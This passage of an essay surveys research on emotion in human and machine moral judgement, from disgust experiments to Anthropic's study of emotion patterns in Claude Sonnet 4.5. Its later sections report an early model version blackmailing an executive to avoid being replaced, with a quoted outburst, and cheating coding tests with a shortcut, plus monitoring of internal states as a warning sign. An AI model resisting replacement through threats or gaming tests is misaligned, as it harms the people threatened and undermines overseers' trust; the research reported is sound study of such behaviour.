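In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) object to classifying people's reasoning by their answers. If someone would divert the trolley, researchers usually infer that she reasoned as a utilitarian, and if she wouldn't, that she reasoned as a deontologist. That inference is sound only if people reason in no other way, each kind of reasoning always leads to the answer researchers associate with it, and nobody makes mistakes. If 50 people out of 100 would divert the trolley, there may be 50 utilitarians and 50 deontologists, or all 100 may be guessing. Someone might also refuse to push a man in front of a trolley for the utilitarian reason that he probably wouldn't stop it.

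Quinlan and Cohen conclude that these methods make the theory impossible to falsify. That seems too strong, since Greene agreed that the corrected reaction times challenged it. But the evidence for the theory is modest. The meta-analysis *Intuitive deontology?* (2025) pooled 731 effects from 139 experimental studies and found that relying on intuition multiplied the odds of a deontological verdict by 1.18. So if half of people refused to do harm after reflection, about 54% would refuse on intuition. Not every pooled analysis finds an effect that large, and some research points the other way. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that thinking about reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

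Intuition needn't involve emotion, either. A fluent speaker notices at once that "he go home" is wrong without having to feel anything about it.

### Disgust

To test whether emotion changes a moral judgement, experimenters have to change the emotion, and many have used disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain why disgust is a good choice. Anger usually includes the thought that somebody has done wrong, so making volunteers angry may also give them a moral opinion, whereas a bad smell can disgust them without giving them one.

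Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt published the first experiments of this kind in 2005. They hypnotised volunteers to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The volunteers then judged stories about wrongdoing, such as a politician accepting bribes, and were harsher when a story contained their word. One story in the second experiment described Dan, a student representative who chooses discussion topics to interest both students and professors. Disgust raised the average wrongness rating from about 3 to about 14 out of 100, and some people struggled to explain what Dan had done wrong. Wheatley and Haidt analysed the answers of fewer than 70 people in each experiment.

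In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues tried four other ways of disgusting people, each on about 40 to 135 volunteers. Some volunteers judged moral stories near a fart spray or at a filthy desk. Others first wrote about something disgusting from their own lives, or watched a film scene in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet. Disgusted volunteers judged more harshly, but in every experiment except the one with the spray, they did so only if they paid a lot of attention to their bodily sensations.

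Other researchers often failed to find these effects. One team used a fart spray and another used disgusting pictures, and neither found that it made people's verdicts harsher. Schnall had also reported that volunteers judged less harshly if they washed their hands after the toilet scene. Another team repeated this experiment with enough people to have a 99% chance of detecting the effect, and found no difference. In 2016 David Johnson and colleagues repeated the writing experiment with more than a thousand people and also found no effect.

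Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, including 19 that nobody had published. Their full collection covered 5,102 people. They expressed each result as a standardised difference:

d = (average severity with disgust − average severity without it) / standard deviation

The average effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted volunteer would be harsher than a randomly chosen other volunteer about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The average was 0.17 in published experiments but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers and journals were more likely to publish positive results. Landy and Goodwin used a standard correction that estimates the number of missing results by measuring how lopsided the published ones are. It added ten imaginary studies and reduced the average effect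 to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

The correction is an informed guess about studies that may not exist, so it doesn't prove that the effect is zero. But any average effect is probably small. If the true value of d were 0.11, an experimenter would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas the experiment with the filthy desk had about 40 people in total.

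Even 0.11 may be too high. Volunteers at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for putting them there, and viewers of the toilet scene may disapprove of the addict. In either case, moral disapproval rather than disgust might have made their later verdicts harsher. Two results favour disgust as the cause. Smells and tastes had clearly larger effects than pictures. And in 13 studies of acts that weren't wrong at all, like Dan's, disgust made people somewhat more critical (d = 0.21), though the unpublished studies alone showed no significant effect.

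Other studies compare people who are easily disgusted with people who aren't. Those who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgements, but *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) found that sensitivity to many feelings, not just disgust, goes with more extreme evaluations of many kinds, not just moral ones.

### Comedy, a drug and a fake gun

Pleasant feelings may also affect moral judgement. In 2006 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed about 80 people either a comedy sketch or part of a dull documentary. About a quarter of those who watched the comedy approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, compared with fewer than one in ten of the others. The clip made no comparable difference to verdicts about diverting the trolley. We would expect this if amusement counteracted the horror of pushing him, but so few people approved in either group that a handful of different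 answers would have changed the result.

In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave about 30 healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. On other days the same people took a placebo or a drug that acts mainly on a different chemical. After taking citalopram, they were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was personal and emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where a rejection costs the other player money. Both effects were stronger in people with more empathy.

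Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex differ from healthy people in the opposite direction on both tests. Crockett proposes that serotonin makes people more averse to hurting others. However, citalopram acts throughout the brain, and it might instead have made the volunteers more cautious about drastic action. Their verdicts on impersonal harm did not change, which counts against this, though diverting a trolley may seem less drastic than pushing someone. The experiment also had only thirty volunteers, which is very few for comparing effects between more and less empathic people.

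In 2012, Fiery Cushman and colleagues measured bodily reactions in an experiment with about a hundred people. Some performed pretend acts of violence that they knew would hurt nobody, such as firing a disabled gun at the experimenter's face, hitting a fake leg with a hammer and smashing a baby doll against a table. Others watched the experimenter do the same things, or made similar movements that didn't resemble violence. Those who performed the pretend violence themselves had the most narrowing of blood vessels away from the heart, which is a sign of stress. People whose vessels narrowed more during a separate stressful task were also less willing to endorse harm in moral dilemmas.

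The last finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that a general tendency to react with aversion may affect moral verdicts. The volunteers in the doll experiment presumably didn't think it was wrong to hit a doll when a researcher had asked them to, but their bodies reacted anyway, so this kind of aversion isn't enough for a moral judgement. A sentimentalist could reply that it is the wrong kind, since disapproval is a feeling towards a person who has done something, and nobody in the experiment had done anything to disapprove of.

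### Whether the feeling comes first

Haidt proposed in 2001 that "moral intuitions (including moral emotions) come first and directly cause moral judgments". In his view, people reason afterwards, mostly to defend a verdict they have already reached. He thinks a person who condemns incest feels a flash of revulsion and knows at once that it is wrong. His theory is called *social intuitionism* because he also thinks people change their minds mainly through other people, whose arguments give them new intuitions.

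Haidt supported this with interviews about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and are glad they did it. Many students said this was wrong and kept saying so after the interviewer had answered all their reasons. But in 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people didn't believe the story was harmless. They may have had a reason all along, which was that sleeping with a sibling is likely to end badly.

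Royzman had also tested how disgust competes with concern for others. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment in which participants judged a case where someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their verdicts better than the balance between their disgust and their sympathy did. That balance should have predicted the verdicts if they depended on whichever emotion was stronger.

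In a 2009 review, Bryce Huebner, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser argued that the evidence didn't show that emotion is necessary for moral judgement. They pointed out that emotion might instead move people to act on a judgement they have already made, or direct their attention before they make it. Suppose a woman sees a man's foot hit a dog. She isn't angry with him while she thinks he tripped, but becomes angry when she realises that he meant to do it, so she must have worked out something about his intentions first. Huebner and his colleagues think that this kind of analysis, which may be fast and unconscious, could produce both the judgement and the anger.

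A sentimentalist can answer that she has only worked out the facts and doesn't judge the man until she is angry. Brain scans like Greene's are too slow to settle this, because the changes in blood flow they measure take several seconds. Malle and Robbins cite some newer evidence that moral cognition may come before emotion, but even if the order were established, it wouldn't show which of the two was the moral judgement.

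Joshua May accepts in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that feelings sometimes influence moral judgement, but thinks the effect is usually slight. For example, Dan's average rating of 14 out of 100 was still close to "not wrong at all", and most volunteers who judged the corrupt politician would have condemned him without hypnosis. The small effects in the disgust experiments fit this view well. The comedy experiment fits it less well, because it seems to have changed some people's answers from no to yes.

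### What an influence on judgement can show

These experiments mainly test one of emotion's five possible roles, its part in making the judgement. They can't reveal much about noticing what matters, because the stories already include the relevant facts. They also reveal little about learning morality, or about answering for one's actions, since no volunteer has actually pushed anyone. A few results also bear on motivation. The volunteers' stress when they hit the doll suggests how a feeling could hold someone back from violence, and players in the ultimatum game make a choice as well as give an opinion.

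Even for judgement, saying that emotion has an influence is a much weaker claim than many sentimentalists make. Hunger may lead an examiner to mark essays more harshly without being part of her judgement. She might treat the unpleasant feeling as information about the essay, or be too distracted to notice its merits. Landy and Goodwin distinguish between using disgust as a sign of how bad an act is and disgust being part of the disapproval itself. Both ideas predict that disgust will make verdicts harsher, so the experiments couldn't have decided between them even if the effect had been large.

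The weak effect of disgust doesn't refute sentimentalism either. Hume thought people correct for distance and luck, and volunteers who know a spray has made them queasy may correct for that too. A better test would change the emotion the act itself provokes, but this is hard without also changing people's reasons. For example, an experimenter could make readers less angry with the man who kicked the dog by telling them the dog was biting a child. They would then judge him less harshly, but they would also have learned a good reason to do so.

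Some psychologists think it is impossible to compare judgements with and without affect. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, describe a theory on which people never decide anything without affect, meaning some feeling of pleasantness or unpleasantness and of calm or arousal. On this theory, every moral judgement requires affect, but not emotions such as anger. They conclude that a machine designed to match human moral intuitions should take account of people's affect. But the theory applies to every kind of thinking, including arithmetic, which calculators do without affect. The theory alone therefore doesn't show that a machine would need affect to judge that something was wrong.

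## Machines with emotion-like mechanisms

Engineers can start with a machine that has no emotions, add a mechanism that serves some of the functions of an emotion, and see how the machine's behaviour changes. Researchers can't do this with patients and volunteers, who already have emotions. For decades, engineers designed these mechanisms by hand. More recently, language models have acquired something similar from human writing, though nobody set out to build it.

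### Kismet

Kismet, the MIT robot that Coeckelbergh mentioned, was a head with movable eyes, eyebrows, ears and lips. Cynthia Breazeal built it in the late 1990s. Its software contained three drives, for company, play and rest. Each was a number that drifted out of its target range unless Kismet got the corresponding company, play or rest. When Kismet had been alone for a while, its drive for company made it look for faces rather than toys. When somebody came too close or waved a toy too wildly, it turned away.

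Kismet's software also rated events by how arousing and pleasant they were, and by whether the robot should approach or withdraw. Together these ratings selected a state such as joy, fear or sorrow, which changed the robot's face and behaviour. Another program distinguished praise from scolding by the speaker's tone of voice. When a visitor scolded Kismet, it lowered its head and its ears drooped.

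Breazeal wanted people to treat Kismet somewhat as parents treat a baby, so its expressions had to give them information about its state. That required drives, which a robot designed only to make a sad face would not need. Kismet turned away when a visitor overwhelmed it, not at random, so she could learn to move back. Its displays were therefore good evidence of its functional emotions, unlike the tears of a robot that cries at every funeral regardless of its internal state.

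Kismet's emotions had no moral content, though. It reacted to tone and didn't understand words, so it would have drooped even if someone had sternly thanked it for saving a life. A mechanism like this can direct a robot's attention and prompt it to act without giving it any idea of right and wrong.

### A number called guilt

In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) described software that uses a quantity they call guilt to change what a robot does. They illustrated it with simulated warfare, but believed the method could also work in other settings, such as the care of old people.

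The simulated robot already had moral rules. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe an "ethical governor" that checks every proposed attack against prohibitions from the laws of war. In one test, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. The governor blocks the attack because it classes the cemetery as a protected cultural site.

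The adaptor deals with harm that happens anyway. Before an attack, the robot forecasts the damage to civilians and their property. Afterwards it estimates the actual damage, and if this exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, its guilt rises. Criticism from its operators can raise it too. The amount depends on this formula:

guilt from an event = a × (β − θ)

Here β measures how much guilt the event should produce, θ is a threshold the robot's designers set, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. Arkin and colleagues adapted the formula from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck. In that model, the same expression gives the logarithm of the odds that a person will feel guilty. If a is 1 and β exceeds θ by 2, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. In the robot, the expression gives an amount of guilt rather than a probability.

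Suppose a care robot lifts people out of bed. Its designers assign 20 points to each bruise the robot didn't expect and 10 to each complaint from a nurse, and they set θ to 5 and a to 0.5. At a total of 20 the robot loses its fast lifting mode, and at 40 it may no longer lift anyone, although it can still fetch blankets.

- On Monday it causes one bruise and gets one complaint, so β is 30. Its guilt rises by 0.5 × (30 − 5), or 12.5.
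- On Wednesday it causes two bruises and gets one complaint, so β is 50. Its guilt rises by 22.5 to 35, and it loses the fast mode.
- On Friday it causes one more bruise, so β is 20. Its guilt rises by 7.5 to 42.5, and it stops lifting people.

The total never falls by itself. In Arkin and colleagues' design, guilt can only increase during a mission, unless an operator overrides the system.

Their example involves an unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs a target after forecasting no harm to civilians, but kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The robot's guilt rises by 57.75, on a scale with a maximum of 100, which is enough to disable the bombs. It attacks the next target with missiles and kills more civilians than it expected, and its guilt reaches the maximum. All its weapons then switch off, though it can still do reconnaissance.

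It is not obvious what the number adds to a rule. "Stop lifting people when your total reaches 40" is itself a rule, and a programmer could write it without mentioning guilt. The total gives the robot a memory and combines different kinds of harm, so several small accidents can lead to a restriction that none would have justified alone. Penalty points on a driving licence do this too, and a driver with enough points loses his licence whether or not he is sorry.

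A person's guilt usually does more than this adaptor does. As Arkin and colleagues point out, guilt concerns a particular act and gives someone the chance to reconsider it. When the helicopter's forecast was wrong on the first attack, the adaptor took away its bombs but did not correct the forecast, so the forecast was wrong again on the second. The design includes a later review in which the robot could derive new prohibitions from its mistakes, but Arkin and colleagues had not built this part. The robot also does not try to make amends, although the psychological model they started from includes the wish to do so.

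The weights also make this guilt an odd measure of wrongdoing. The two civilian deaths added only one point each. Exceeding the number of civilian deaths allowed for a target of that importance added 50, and exceeding the allowed damage to buildings added 25. The total of 77 was then multiplied by 0.75, the factor for a mission of medium importance, to give 57.75. If the same two deaths had been within the allowance and the building had survived, the robot's guilt would have risen by only 1.5. On a very important mission, the factor would be 0.5. Arkin and colleagues stress that all these numbers are arbitrary placeholders. But the design itself makes guilt depend on the mission's importance, and a soldier who felt less guilty about dead bystanders because his mission mattered more might be right or might be making excuses.

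They leave out compassion, partly because they found few models of it. They contend that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war still exhibits compassion, since those laws protect civilians and the wounded. This confuses acting as morality requires with acting for a moral reason. Kant's prudent merchant treats his customers fairly because it is good for business, and a robot could likewise obey laws written out of compassion without having any itself.

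Arkin and colleagues claim only that a robot that gives up its weapons after unexpected harm is better than one that doesn't, not that the robot experiences guilt. This claim seems right, and the design addresses a weakness of rules. The governor can apply a prohibition correctly and still allow a disaster if its information is wrong, and the adaptor at least makes the next disaster smaller.

### Giving a robot something to lose

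Guilt in the adaptor is about harm to other people, but nothing is at stake for the robot itself. In 2016 Christian Balkenius, Lola Cañamero and colleagues proposed the opposite order, in which a robot's values would come first from the needs of its own body, such as energy. They argued that moral emotions work much like the other emotions people use to value things and make decisions, and that a robot could learn them by observing others. It would also have to learn what its actions cause, who is responsible for an outcome, and what other people are trying to achieve. They thought these abilities could lay the foundation for robots that feel guilt, shame, pride and compassion.

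This proposal responds to an objection suggested by Nussbaum's theory, that a robot can't be afraid because it has nothing to lose. A robot that can run out of the power it needs does have something to lose, at least in the sense that it will work to avoid running out. Whether running out matters to the robot in any further sense is as hard to establish as whether the robot feels anything.

Having needs doesn't make anyone moral, since psychopaths have needs too. A hospital robot with a strong need to recharge and no concern for others might unplug a ventilator to charge itself. The moral part of the proposal therefore depends on the later steps, in which the robot learns about other people's goals and about responsibility. The robot's own experience would help it least in these steps. It might recognise from its own case that a flat battery is bad for another robot, but it would have to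 learn in some other way why a child is frightened of the dark.

Engineers have built only small parts of such a robot. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) survey attempts to build emotional states into the way AI systems represent things and make decisions. They say such states need not imply that the systems feel anything. In one of their examples, versions of the humanoid robot iCub with battery sensors move more cautiously and cut back on some activities as their power runs down. This behaviour, which nobody labelled anxiety in the program, came about because running out of power would have stopped the robot from completing its task.

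In the survey, Li and colleagues rate twelve functions of artificial emotion by how far engineers have developed them. Only one, producing output in an emotional style that a user has asked for, gets the highest rating, "mature". Three are "partial": expressing emotion to keep people company, learning from people's ratings of a system's responses, and memory that gives priority to emotionally important events. Three more, including the iCub's caution, are "early". The other five are "absent", including bodily needs that motivate a robot to preserve itself, truthful reports by a system about its own emotional state, and a safety device that would switch off an emotion when it became too strong.

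Two of the survey's authors made these ratings using their own criteria. "Absent" seems harsh for bodily needs, since Kismet had simple drives in the 1990s. But the overall pattern is plausible, because it is easier to make a machine express an emotion than to give it one that usefully guides its behaviour. If so, a machine that looks sad but still switches off the crying child's light would be easier to build than one whose sadness stops it from doing so.

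Li and colleagues also conclude that machines do not need emotion for narrow tasks but may need it if they are highly autonomous. AlphaGo plays the board game Go without an emotional mechanism, and in one experiment a robot that apologised and showed emotion seemed more personable but took significantly longer to finish a task with its human partner. They also support their conclusion by citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who identifies a machine's emotions with signals of cost and predictions of how well things will turn out. His definition implies that autonomous machines will probably have emotions, but it is so broad that a chess program may already have them.

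The survey is less careful about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason mainly by trial and error. The model sometimes produced surprising insights, and Li and colleagues suggest that it may appear to feel satisfaction or excitement about its own reasoning. Its words are poor evidence of such feelings, because it could have learned to write excitedly about solving a problem from people who write that way. To find out whether an emotional state has any effect in the model, researchers have to look at what happens inside it.

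### Patterns for 171 emotions

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a search for emotion-like mechanisms in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had reason to expect something like emotions in the model. A language model first learns to predict human writing, and angry customers write differently from satisfied ones, so representing a writer's emotion helps with prediction. Developers then train the model to play the part of a helpful assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about how people behave. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

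The researchers compiled a list of 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They asked the model to write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity, and identified the pattern characteristic of each.

As a model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers. In a simplified model with only three numbers, the state might average (5, 2, 1) during stories about fear and (3, 2, 2) during stories about emotions in general. The difference, (2, 0, −1), can serve as the pattern for "afraid". To measure how strongly the pattern is present in a new state, we multiply the corresponding numbers and add the results. A state of (6, 1, 0) scores 12 and a state of (3, 4, 3) scores 3, so the pattern is stronger in the first. Researchers can also *steer*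 the model by adding some of the pattern to its state as it processes text. Adding half of the pattern to (3, 4, 3) gives (4, 4, 2.5), which raises the score from 3 to 5.5.

A pattern obtained in this way might detect only emotional words. Anthropic's researchers therefore checked the patterns on a large, varied collection of documents and found that each was strongest in passages clearly connected with its emotion. They also wrote messages in which a user says how much Tylenol, a common painkiller, he has taken and asks for advice. The messages differed only in the dose. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker just before the model began its reply. The messages contained no frightening words, so the change must have depended on information about the drug that the model had learned.

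Someone could still object that the pattern represents danger rather than fear. Frightened characters are usually in danger, so stories about fear would produce the pattern in either case. This objection is weaker on theories that define an emotion by how it evaluates the world, because fear consists largely in taking something to be dangerous. On theories that identify emotions with states that motivate behaviour, the pattern would have to influence behaviour to count as fear.

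### Changing what the model does

Anthropic first tested this on the model's preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from attractive ones, such as being trusted with something important, to repugnant ones, such as helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings. They showed the model pairs of these and recorded which it chose. Which patterns an activity activated was a strong predictor of how much the model preferred it, and the model usually chose activities that activated patterns for pleasant emotions.

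A correlation like this could arise even if the patterns had no effect on the model's choices. The model might recognise that fraud is harmful, reject it for that reason, and separately represent it as unpleasant. To test this, the researchers steered the model with patterns for particular emotions while it read one of the options. Patterns for pleasant emotions increased its preference for that option, which suggests that the patterns contribute to the choice.

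In another experiment, the model played Alex, an assistant that handled email at an imaginary company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace Alex with another AI system, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Alex could therefore try to prevent the replacement by threatening to expose him. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across a set of similar scenarios, this version resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Anthropic says that the released model rarely does so.

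The "desperate" pattern first became active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, so the pattern was representing someone else's desperation. It became active again while the model was writing its own response, rising sharply as the model noted that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

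Steering showed that the pattern affected the outcome. Adding "desperate" made blackmail more common, while adding "calm" made it less common. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme responses, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant. A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail too, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten the executive with exposure.

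The researchers found similar effects when they gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. One task was to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than any correct function could. The model identified a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the code passed the tests. Across a set of such tasks, adding the "desperate" pattern increased cheating and adding the "calm" pattern reduced it.

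When the researchers weakened "calm", the model's writing became agitated, with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning remained composed and methodical. A functional emotion influenced the model's conduct there without showing in its writing, which is a different problem from the one that worries Coeckelbergh's critics, that machines display emotions they don't have.

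For that reason Anthropic suggests that developers could monitor the patterns directly, as an early warning that a model is about to misbehave. It also warns against simply training models to express less emotion, because this might teach them to hide the underlying states. Instead, developers could choose training texts in which people handle pressure well. These suggestions are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them.

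### How far the evidence goes

Steering is a crude intervention, and a strong enough push in any direction might disrupt a model's reasoning. But disruption alone wouldn't explain why steering towards "desperate" and "calm" changed the amount of blackmail in opposite directions. It might explain why the model gave up its own advantage when steered strongly towards anger, but an enraged person might do that too, so that result fits either explanation.

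The steering experiments also don't show whether the patterns changed the model's moral judgement. A desperate man may rob a shop while knowing that it is wrong, or he may persuade himself that the owner deserves it. Researchers could test which happens in the model by strengthening the "desperate" pattern and asking whether blackmail is wrong. If the model still said yes but blackmailed the executive more often, the pattern would affect its conduct more than its verdicts. The studies of brain-damaged patients left a similar gap, because researchers asked people what they would do, not what was right. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what moves a machine to act than about what its judgements consist of.

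The patterns also differ from human emotions in how long they last. Anthropic describes them as mainly "local", meaning that they represent whatever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent her grief, and may return to representing Claude's own reactions when the story ends. There is little sign that they amount to a lasting mood, whereas a person who had blackmailed a colleague might feel guilty for years. The guilt in Arkin and Ulam's robot persists until someone reviews the mission, but it responds only to the few kinds of harm that its designers listed, while Claude's patterns respond to almost anything people write about.

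It is also unclear whose emotions they are. The desperation in the blackmail test may belong to Alex, a character the model is playing, as jealousy belongs to Othello and not to the actor. This matters a lot for whether anyone is suffering, but less for the executive, because a model that controls a real email account can send a real threat while playing a part.

Another limit is that the researchers looked for 171 emotions that people have named, so they could miss any state that has no human name. Li and colleagues similarly criticise systems that generate emotional content from labels, because they think labels confine a machine's emotions to human categories. They suggest that models might instead discover emotional dimensions of their own. If an unnamed state led a model to cheat, a monitor designed to detect only desperation might miss it.

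Work by outsiders on other models is important because Anthropic was studying a model it sells, and other researchers can't examine that model's internal activity in the same way. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a search for the components of language models that produce emotional expression. The researchers guided a model to express different emotions in response to texts that contained no emotion words. They argue that any differences in its internal activity must then come from the emotion mechanism, not the texts.

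This removes one alternative explanation, but some of the activity might still arise because sounding angry is a different task from sounding happy. An actor who is told to shout uses different muscles from one who is told to whisper, whatever either of them feels. The study also looks only at how models express emotion, while Anthropic's most important results are about what models do when they may express none.

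In *How emotions affect LLMs*, neuroscientists at Stanford University's Luo Lab think that Anthropic's experiments support a kind of psychiatric monitoring and treatment for language models. But they consider it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in a brain. If they can't, the experiments don't help settle whether human morality depends on emotion. For example, desperation might lead to blackmail through a different process in a model than in a person.

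None of this work is evidence that a machine feels anything. Anthropic says its results don't show whether language models have subjective experiences. The patterns count as functional emotions because they influence the model's choices.

### Which part is missing

In 2010 Coeckelbergh could say that current robots had no emotions without explaining much further, although Kismet was already a partial exception. The claim is now too vague to assess unless whoever makes it specifies which part of an emotion machines lack. The table compares the three systems on the parts that emotion theorists distinguish and on how long each system's emotion-like state lasts.

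| Part of an emotion | Kismet | Arkin and Ulam's robot | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Compares what it sees and hears with its drives | Compares actual harm with its forecast | Responds to the meaning of a text, including unstated danger |
| Bodily change | Movements of the head and face | None | None |
| Expression | Face, posture and voice | None to speak of | Words, but sometimes nothing visible |
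| Tendency to act | Approaches or turns away | Loses its most destructive options | Becomes more or less likely to choose an option, cheat or blackmail |
| Duration | Changes as its drives drift | Lasts until a review | Mostly follows the current text |
| Feeling | No evidence | Its designers do not claim it | No evidence |

Machines may well lack feeling, but this excludes them from moral judgement only if morality depends on felt emotions. Evidence that people need emotions to notice suffering or resist temptation doesn't establish that it does, because functional emotions might be enough. And if Semler is right that a moral agent doesn't need experience, the lack of feeling wouldn't exclude machines.

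A follower of William James might say instead that the machine lacks a body whose changes it can perceive. This objection applies to Claude but need not apply to a robot with the right sensors. A follower of Nussbaum would ask whether anything matters to the machine's own life. The model that blackmailed the executive to avoid replacement acted as if it had something at stake. But it had learned from human stories how characters behave when somebody threatens their existence, and it could have reproduced that behaviour without having a life that could go well or badly.

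Coeckelbergh thought that robots without emotions would be dangerous, and the experiments partly support him. Weakening nervousness made the model more willing to blackmail, much as people with blunted social emotions were more willing to do harm in some dilemmas. But desperation made its behaviour worse, which is consistent with the Andersons' view that emotions can interfere with doing the right thing. A designer who wants a machine to behave well therefore has to know which emotions it has, what sets them off and how strong they become, rather than just adding or removing emotion.

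Even the states that improved the model's conduct were not clearly moral. Calm people sometimes commit terrible crimes, and nervousness can restrain a thief who cares only about getting caught. Guilt and compassion are more closely tied to morality because they concern the person who suffers. Researchers could test for something like compassion by strengthening a pattern for sympathy with the executive when nobody would ever discover the blackmail, and checking whether the model left him alone.

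## How machines answer moral questions, and how people judge them

Anyone can ask a commercial language model a moral question, but few researchers can examine what happens inside it, and a good answer reveals little about how the model reached it. For example, the care robot trained on carers' conversations might be frank at the right moments because its patients are clear-headed, or only because it is morning.

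A tester can find out whether the robot is responding to the patients or to the clock by varying one detail at a time. She could describe one patient who is clear-headed at three in the afternoon and another who is confused at nine in the morning. If the robot is frank with the first and gentle with the second, it is responding to the patients. More generally, a model that answers for relevant reasons should keep its answer when a morally irrelevant detail changes, and change it when a relevant one does. It has to do both, because a program that called everything wrong would also keep its answer when an irrelevant detail changed.

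People disagree about which details are morally relevant, so many researchers change something that almost nobody thinks should affect the answer, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options.

### Answering no to both questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that language models are prone to answering no to a moral question even when it is reworded so that no means the opposite choice. 404 Media illustrated this with the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Anyone who would help should say yes when asked whether they would leave the meeting to help, and no when asked whether they would stay in the meeting rather than help. A model with this bias might answer no to both.

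Cheung and colleagues first compared the answers of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", which people were not. A third, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from the internet forum Reddit. The models showed both biases again and the participants showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Cheung and colleagues think the biases probably come from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

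A model's bias towards answering "no" is a mistake, because the roommate needs help just as badly however the question is phrased. A preference for inaction counts less against the model, because it might be a moral view. Many people reasonably think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for a particular outcome. In one of their scenarios, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and you are asked whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and you are asked whether to stop him. If you want the deer to die quickly, you should answer yes and then no, and if you want it to live, you should answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both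 times chooses inaction in both versions, even though the deer is left to suffer in the first and dies in the second.

To find difficult cases, the researchers had a language model answer 657 pairs of this kind in the role of five different moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of the philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes, and gave these to eight other models, none of them among the most capable of 2026. The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small model that anyone can download. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the small version of Llama 3.1 chose inaction both times in 49% of pairs, and the large version in 11%.

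Gemini was less consistent than it appears from the 6% of pairs in which it declined to act both times. In another 23% it chose to act both times, which also produces opposite outcomes, so its preferred outcome changed in 29% of pairs. The large Llama model's preferred outcome changed in only about 16%. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced their preference for inaction, but sometimes led them to act in both versions instead.

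These percentages would be lower for ordinary questions. On average, the eight models chose inaction twice in about 30% of the selected pairs and in about 12% of a sample of the pairs that Lee and colleagues had discarded. A double "no" is also not always a failure. Somebody might refuse to order the deer's death and also refuse to overrule a friend who had already decided on it. That is a coherent position about whose decision it is, but the test counts it as bias.

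### Separating the view from the format

A model that answers "no" to a yes-or-no moral question may be rejecting the act, but it may also favour the word "no" or whichever option comes last. To separate these effects, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with different amounts of reasoning before they answered. The models responded to twenty dilemmas in many equivalent forms, 1.35 million times in total.

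In each dilemma, one option broke a moral rule or harmed somebody for the greater good. Some questions asked whether the model approved of this option and others whether it opposed it. The bias is a difference between two rates of support for the option:

bias = support when "yes" means support − support when "no" means support
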